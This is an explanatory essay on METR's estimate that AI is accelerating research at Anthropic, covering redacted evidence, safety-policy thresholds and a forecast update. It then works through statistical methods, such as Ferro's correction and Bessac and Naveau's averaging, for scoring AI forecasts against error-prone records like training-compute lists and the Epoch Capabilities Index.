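METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

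The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as how to estimate the difficulty of test questions, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is well below the 95% interval, so the interval leaves out part of the uncertainty, as METR's intervals for time horizons also do.

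When METR included AI models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio depends on the earlier rate as much as on recent progress. If the true earlier rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would give a ratio of 1.45.

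The estimate also depends on which AI models are included. Adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). With only public models, a reader could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

None of these ratios measures how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. 新智元 reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that the public version omits the evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

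Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see roughly what is missing but can't redo the analysis. Even full publication might not have settled how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain uncertain.

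The public version of Anthropic's August risk report omitted some of the detail in the private version. It said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

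The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra quotes it, the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and requires that AI plausibly be the cause. METR used a different baseline, the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The news report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares the present pace with that of a year earlier. Whether a forecast of "twice as fast" comes true could therefore depend on the baseline. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's AI models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

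### The November 2026 forecast update

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project built a new forecast on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Taking 80% of the increase in METR's index ratio gives about the same figure:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

METR's lowest and highest values, 1.3 and 3, would give 1.24 and 2.6. If the overall pace of progress doubled but AI caused only half the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be 1.5.

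The 1.7 figure surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

The speed-up from AI was also ahead of *AI 2027*, by five months according to Lifland and colleagues. This implies that the scenario reaches 1.7 in about April 2027 and is somewhat lower in November 2026. At the end of 2025, the scenario had looked too fast, with measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Both assessments can be right, because they cover different periods and mostly different quantities. But the five-month lead depends on the 1.7 estimate, and much or all of it could disappear if the speed-up is 1.24. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also described 2027 as their most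 likely year for human-level AI rather than their median, so progress that matches the scenario doesn't necessarily match their full forecast.

Lifland and colleagues then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather keep its AI systems as researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their main model simulates many futures, and they kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date among these was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the predictions later. A simpler extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the amount of research that AI does at Anthropic gave late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported labour speed-ups gave mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues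 all now expect this AI to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

The rough agreement between these methods gives less support to their dates than it seems to, because they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. An error in that evidence would shift several of the dates together. Selecting only the simulations that match 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as exact.

Suppose the August forecast had a median of 1.25 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and METR's evidence implies 1.7 with an 80% interval from 1.24 to 2.6. If both distributions are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, combining them gives about 1.4. But a result this unlikely under the forecasting model is also evidence that the model is wrong, which is a good reason not to combine the two mechanically. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no strong conclusions. Someone who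 still trusted the August forecast would have revised it less than they did.

The update made the 1.7 an input to the new forecasts, so a close match with it for November 2026 should not count as a success in a later backtest. Testing the forecasts requires later values, preferably from more than one company.

### Should forecasters trust insiders?

The main argument for using insiders' estimates is that only a developer knows how good its unreleased AI models are and how its researchers use them. Outside trials have also become less informative as AI has become more useful, because the keenest users refuse to work without it. Forecasters without inside data had expected a much smaller speed-up than METR found.

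Errors in self-reports also affect the estimate of overall progress less than the estimate of researchers' speed-up, because the earlier formula takes a square root. Under that formula, a twelvefold speed-up of researchers' work makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true speed-up is eightfold and overall progress is 1.9 times as fast.

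But nobody knows whether the factor of 1.5 still applies, and participants in that trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. If the true figure is 3 rather than the reported 12, overall progress is 1.4 times as fast. Cotra finds it striking that the staff's figure of about 12 is close to the 10 or so implied by METR's doubling. This is weak confirmation, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to anything from 2.6 to 25 in the table, even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

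Insiders also have interests that could bias their estimates. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR did its work, and investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating. But Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace, and a high estimate brings the company closer to its own safety threshold, so the direction of any bias is unclear. METR's involvement helps because METR saw the private data and could report that Anthropic had redacted evidence. A forecaster has more reason to trust METR's estimate of 2 than the staff's estimate of 12, but should record it with its range, its baseline and the guess about AI's share.

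Companies could improve the data without publishing their algorithms. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ and how they divide their computing power, and that they run randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks, which participating developers could not withhold.

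## Scoring forecasts against uncertain outcomes

Meteorologists have developed statistical methods for grading forecasts against unreliable records, such as pilots' reports of icing and sightings of tornadoes. The same methods work for AI forecasts, within limits.

A common score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. As *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains, it is mathematically a mean squared error. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the event's real probability is q, a forecast of p scores on average

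q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

Proper scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score when they report their actual probabilities for whatever outcome the grader uses. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) showed that when records contain errors, these rules favour good forecasts of the record over good forecasts of the truth. Suppose a dataset lists which AI models used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but misses 10% of those that did and wrongly includes 20% of those that didn't. An AI model with a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold then has a 27% chance of appearing on the list (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

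| Forecast | Average score against the truth | Average score against the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0.090 | 0.226 |
| 25% | 0.113 | 0.198 |

The worse forecast wins, and a longer list with the same error rates would only make its victory more certain.

Ferro also warned that changes in the quality of the records can hide real changes in skill when forecasts are scored. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time scores 0.160 on average with perfect records and 0.184 with the list above. If developers stopped disclosing their compute halfway through a backtest, this forecaster would seem to have got worse.

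Errors in the outcome data can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. According to *Accounting for Observational Uncertainty in Forecast Verification*, ignoring these errors can overstate or understate skill, depending on the kind of error. For example, if someone fills gaps in a compute dataset by assuming that the trend continued, forecasts that follow the trend will score better than they should.

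### Ferro's correction

Ferro's solution is to change the score so that the errors in the record cancel out on average. The corrected score uses only the recorded outcome, but its expected value equals the ordinary score that the true outcome would have given. For a yes-or-no event, this condition gives two equations, one for each true outcome. Call the rate of missed events a, the rate of false positives b, and the ordinary scores for a true yes and a true no S₁ and S₀. The solution is

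recorded as yes: ((1 − b) × S₁ − a × S₀) / (1 − a − b)
recorded as no: ((1 − a) × S₀ − b × S₁) / (1 − a − b)

Take a forecast of 0.8 that an AI model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 as before. The ordinary scores are 0.04 and 0.64, so the corrected ones are

recorded as yes: (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) / 0.7 = −0.046
recorded as no: (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04) / 0.7 = 0.811

To check that the correction is unbiased, average over the errors in the record. If the AI model really exceeded the threshold, the list includes it 90% of the time:

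0.9 × (−0.046) + 0.1 × 0.811 = 0.04

If it did not, the list still includes it 20% of the time:

0.2 × (−0.046) + 0.8 × 0.811 = 0.64

Both are the scores that perfect records would have given. Although a squared error cannot be negative, the negative corrected score is needed to balance the occasions when the list is wrong, so a single corrected score means little by itself.

The correction also makes scores more variable, because it divides the gap between them by 1 − a − b, here 0.7. For the forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, a grader needs about 2.3 times as many forecasts to measure average skill as precisely as with perfect records. If the two error rates add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. The list is then equally likely to include an AI model whether or not it exceeded the threshold, so it contains no information that a correction could recover.

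When a forecast is of a number rather than a yes-or-no event, the corrected squared error is the ordinary squared error minus the variance of the record's error. In the opening example, the forecast of 10^26 FLOP and the record of 3 × 10^25 are 0.52 orders of magnitude apart, so the squared error is 0.27. If the record has a tenfold 90% band, its error has a standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude and a variance of 0.37. The corrected squared error is then −0.10, which is negative because the miss is smaller than the typical error in such a record. With a threefold band, the corrected squared error is 0.18, equivalent to a miss by a factor of 2.7.

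Subtracting the same error variance from every forecast's score doesn't change which of two point forecasts ranks higher, but errors in the recorded values matter more for forecasts with a stated range. In *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021), a simulated perfect forecast appears too confident because errors spread the recorded values more widely than the true ones. If a forecaster's 90% intervals extend by a factor of three either way and contain 90% of the true values, they will contain about 76% of recorded values with threefold error bands, 54% with tenfold bands and 40% with 31-fold bands. A grader who ignored the recording errors would wrongly call this forecaster overconfident. With tenfold bands, a fair test would widen the forecaster's intervals to a factor of 13, which combines the forecaster's uncertainty with that of the records.

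### Averaging over what may have happened

Bessac and Naveau use the recorded outcome to work out how probable each possible true value is. They then calculate the forecast's ordinary score against each value and average the scores, weighting each by the probability of that value.

This requires one more input than Ferro's method, namely how common the event is. Suppose half of the AI models in question really exceed 10^26 FLOP. With the same error rates, an AI model on the list has an 82% chance of having exceeded the threshold, and one that is not on the list has an 11% chance. The forecast of 0.8 then scores

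recorded as yes: 0.82 × 0.04 + 0.18 × 0.64 = 0.15
recorded as no: 0.11 × 0.04 + 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.57

This gives 0.34 on average, the same as Ferro's correction and scoring against perfect records. But the two possible scores are much closer together than −0.046 and 0.811, and neither is negative. Naveau and Bessac proved that their score never varies more than Ferro's, because it uses the additional information.

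They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the truth. As the errors in the records grew, a statistical test using the ordinary score rejected even a perfect forecast more often. Their score distinguished good forecasts from bad ones about as well as a score based on the truth. They also applied their score to a month of hourly wind speeds from a weather station in Wisconsin. It varied less than the ordinary score and was closer on average to the ideal one.

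If the additional input is wrong, averaging can favour a worse forecast than no correction would. Suppose the grader assumes that half of the AI models exceed the threshold when only 10% do. The averaged score then favours a forecast of 30%, which is further from the truth than the 27% favoured by the uncorrected score. Ferro's correction would still favour 10%. The input is hard to choose for AI because growth keeps changing how common any given level is, and the obvious source for the input is a forecast. A grader who takes it from one of the forecasting models in the contest gives that model an advantage. Averaging is therefore safer when there is good independent evidence about the true values, and Ferro's method is safer when only the error rates are known.

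### How many records it takes

Even an unbiased score may be too noisy to separate two forecasts. Suppose one forecasting model always predicts training compute 0.2 orders of magnitude too high (a factor of 1.6), and another 0.4 too high (a factor of 2.5). Under squared error, the second model scores better only if the recorded values average more than 0.3 orders of magnitude too high, because 0.3 is the midpoint between the two forecasts' errors.

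With n independent records, the standard error of their average is the standard deviation s of one record divided by the square root of n. For the midpoint to lie two standard errors from the truth,

n = (2 × s / 0.3)²

The next table applies this to Epoch AI's three standard bands for compute estimates, which are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

| 90% band, either way | Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | Records needed | Records for an 80% chance of a clear result |
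|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.30 | 5 | 9 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.61 | 17 | 34 |
| Factor of 31 | 0.91 | 37 | 75 |

When the average lead is two standard errors, about half of backtests will show a smaller lead, so the last column gives the number of records needed for an 80% chance of a clear result. With tenfold bands, that number is 34, and Epoch AI listed 33 AI models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

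These numbers are optimistic, since no forecasting model misses by the same amount every time. If the true values also scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.3, each figure in the third column rises by about four. Two forecasts with the same gap between them are also harder to distinguish when the better one is more accurate. If one is exactly right and the other is 0.2 too high, the gap is the same as before, but the midpoint is only 0.1 from the truth. Separating them then takes nine times as many records, or 148 with tenfold bands.

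### When the records share an error

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the records share an error, adding more of them does not reduce it. The table below gives the chance that the worse of the first two forecasts (the one that is 0.4 too high, rather than 0.2) ranks first for different amounts of shared error, assuming tenfold bands.

| Records | No shared error | A tenth of the variance is shared | Half of the variance is shared |
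|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 17 | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 7% | 24% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 6% | 24% |

When half of the variance is shared, going from 17 records to 100 barely helps. Even when only a tenth is shared, neither forecast can lead by two standard errors, however many records there are. For these two forecasts, such a lead is impossible whenever the shared error has a 90% band wider than a factor of about 1.8 either way. An unnoticed assumption about chip utilisation or the number format could easily be off by that much for a whole group of AI models.

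Subtracting the error variance doesn't help when entries share an error. That correction is right on average over many possible values of the shared error, but a backtest contains only one. A second source with different weaknesses helps more than additional entries from the first. For training compute, that could be developers' disclosures or evidence from chip sales. Another option is to grade the growth rate, which doesn't change if every entry is off by the same factor.

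### First-published or revised figures

Some records change after publication, so the grader has to choose which version to score against. Economists have faced this choice for decades. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it in the following months and years.

*A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a collection of data vintages, or dated snapshots, going back to 1965. Researchers can use it to run a forecasting model on the data available at the time rather than on later corrected figures. A backtest that "predicts" 2025 by fitting a trend to METR's present estimates for old AI models uses data that nobody had before 2025.

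Data vintages determine which inputs to use, but evaluators must still choose which version of the outcome to score a forecast against. A revised figure normally rests on more evidence and is closer to the truth, but it may follow a definition that did not exist when the forecaster made the prediction. In 2013, US statisticians began to count research and development as investment, which raised GDP for earlier years too. A forecaster in 2010 could not have been expected to foresee that. The first published figure uses the definition the forecaster knew, but it may contain errors that later revisions correct. Some economists compromise by using the last vintage before a major change of definition.

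With METR's time horizons, a forecast's score can depend heavily on which estimates are used. Suppose someone predicted in August 2025, when GPT-5 was the leading model, that the leading horizon would double by the end of November. Claude Opus 4.5 then took the lead. On METR's old task suite, its horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's, so the forecast was almost exactly right. On the new suite, the ratio was only 1.5, so the forecast was too high. Dividing Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite by GPT-5's on the old one gives 2.3, which makes the forecast look too low.

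The mixed comparison is a mistake, but there is a case for each of the others. The old suite is better for judging whether the forecaster extrapolated the series well, because the forecast was about that series. The new suite is better for judging how fast AI's abilities actually grew, if its tasks are a better sample of the work that matters. Graders should normally accept corrections of plain errors, such as METR's March 2026 fix to its curve-fitting, and apply them to both the starting point and the outcome.

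Forecasters should decide which data to score against before they see the result. Ramon and colleagues, who studied seasonal wind forecasts, warn of the errors that come from picking a reference dataset arbitrarily. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, has a rule for this. It uses Epoch AI's most recent official scores at the end of the year, even if the method has changed, but lets the person resolving the question adjust scores whose meaning has changed. Epoch AI changed the method before the year ended.

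### An index that publishes its uncertainty

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Anthropic adapted for its AECI, takes its method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Because different AI models take overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can place all of them on one scale, even if two of them have no test in common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

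expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. An AI model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope determines how well a benchmark separates AI models. On ARC-AGI, a gain of about 13 index points raises the expected score from 20% to 80%, while the same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which Álvarez and Barry (2026) describe in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method finds the range of values for each quantity that fit the scores, rather than a single best value. It estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and gives each AI model a mean score with a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the model's capability with 90% probability if the method's assumptions hold. The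 fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute, so forecasters can test a trend over time against the index without the circularity that affects some compute estimates.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for AI models stronger than GPT-4. The larger change is that Epoch AI can now publish the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

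Bessac and Naveau's method requires these probabilities. Suppose two forecasters had predicted that Astra would be more capable than Opus 5.5, one with 70% confidence and the other with 90%. The table compares their scores when the grader records a yes and when the grader uses Epoch AI's 72% probability.

| Forecast | Score if recorded as a plain yes | Score averaged over both possibilities |
|---|---|---|
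| 70% | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.234 |

Scoring the outcome as a plain yes makes the bolder forecaster look far better. Averaging the score over both possible outcomes slightly favours the cautious one, because the bolder forecaster, who is 90% sure, scores very badly if Opus 5.5 is really ahead. For the comparison with Fable 5.1, where Epoch AI is 99% sure of the outcome, the bolder forecast scores better under both methods.

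The published intervals do not cover all the uncertainty in the scores, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two AI models therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval is relative to them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which puts it 2.2 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. If new data widened the underlying gap between the two fixed AI models by 10% and left the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 unchanged, Fable 5.2 would drop to 170. Such revisions can happen at any time. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new results can shift the scores even of AI models whose own data have not changed. The index therefore needs dated vintages, or saved copies of the scores as published on each date, just as GDP does.

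The method also cannot handle a benchmark score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. This is probably because, in the method's equation, small differences between scores near 100% correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% requires a capability 33 points above the difficulty, while 99% requires only 22. An AI model's other scores limit the effect, but the strongest models, which forecasters care about most, are also the most likely to have perfect scores.

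Intervals of this kind also cannot capture an error that the benchmarks share. Developers can tune their AI models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. If so, the index may understate the gap between open and closed AI models. A forecast that the gap would close by some date could then appear to come true before the gap had actually closed, and adding more benchmarks with the same problem would not fix this.

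### Guessing the size of the error

Every method described here requires knowing how large the errors in the records are. Ferro's correction needs the two error rates, Bessac and Naveau's also needs the distribution of true values, and the power calculation needs the width of the bands. METR's extrapolation for noisy task times also started from an assumed amount of noise.

If the assumption is wrong, a correction can do more harm than good. In the earlier example of AI models with a 10% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP, suppose the grader still assumes a false-positive rate of 20%.

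| Real false-positive rate | Forecast favoured without correction | Forecast favoured with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 27% | 10% |
| 30% | 36% | 23% |

In the first row, the corrected score favours a forecaster who calls the event impossible, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected result. In the last row, the correction removes only half the bias. Using a single error rate for all AI models is also a simplification, because an entry is much more likely to be wrong for an AI model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^25 FLOP.

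*Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* recommends that meteorologists find the error rates by comparing the records with "gold standard" data or, if there is none, by asking experts. Al-Kandari and Lahiri accurately remeasure a random sample of the recorded items, then use the differences to correct the whole dataset.

For training compute, the accurate measurements come from developers' disclosures, which are not a random sample, because companies that publish their AI models openly tend to disclose more. Estimates for secretive developers may have larger errors or lean in another direction. A regulator that could demand the true figures for a few randomly chosen AI models could settle whether they do, even if it published only the average error. Until then, most error rates for AI data, including Epoch AI's bands, are expert opinion.

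A grader can at least report how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the result. In the comparison of Astra with Opus 5.5, the 90% forecast beats the 70% forecast only if the probability that Astra is more capable exceeds 80%. Epoch AI's 72% is 8 points below that threshold, so a modest error in the index would reverse the ranking. Its 99% for Fable 5.1 could be almost 19 points too high without changing the winner.
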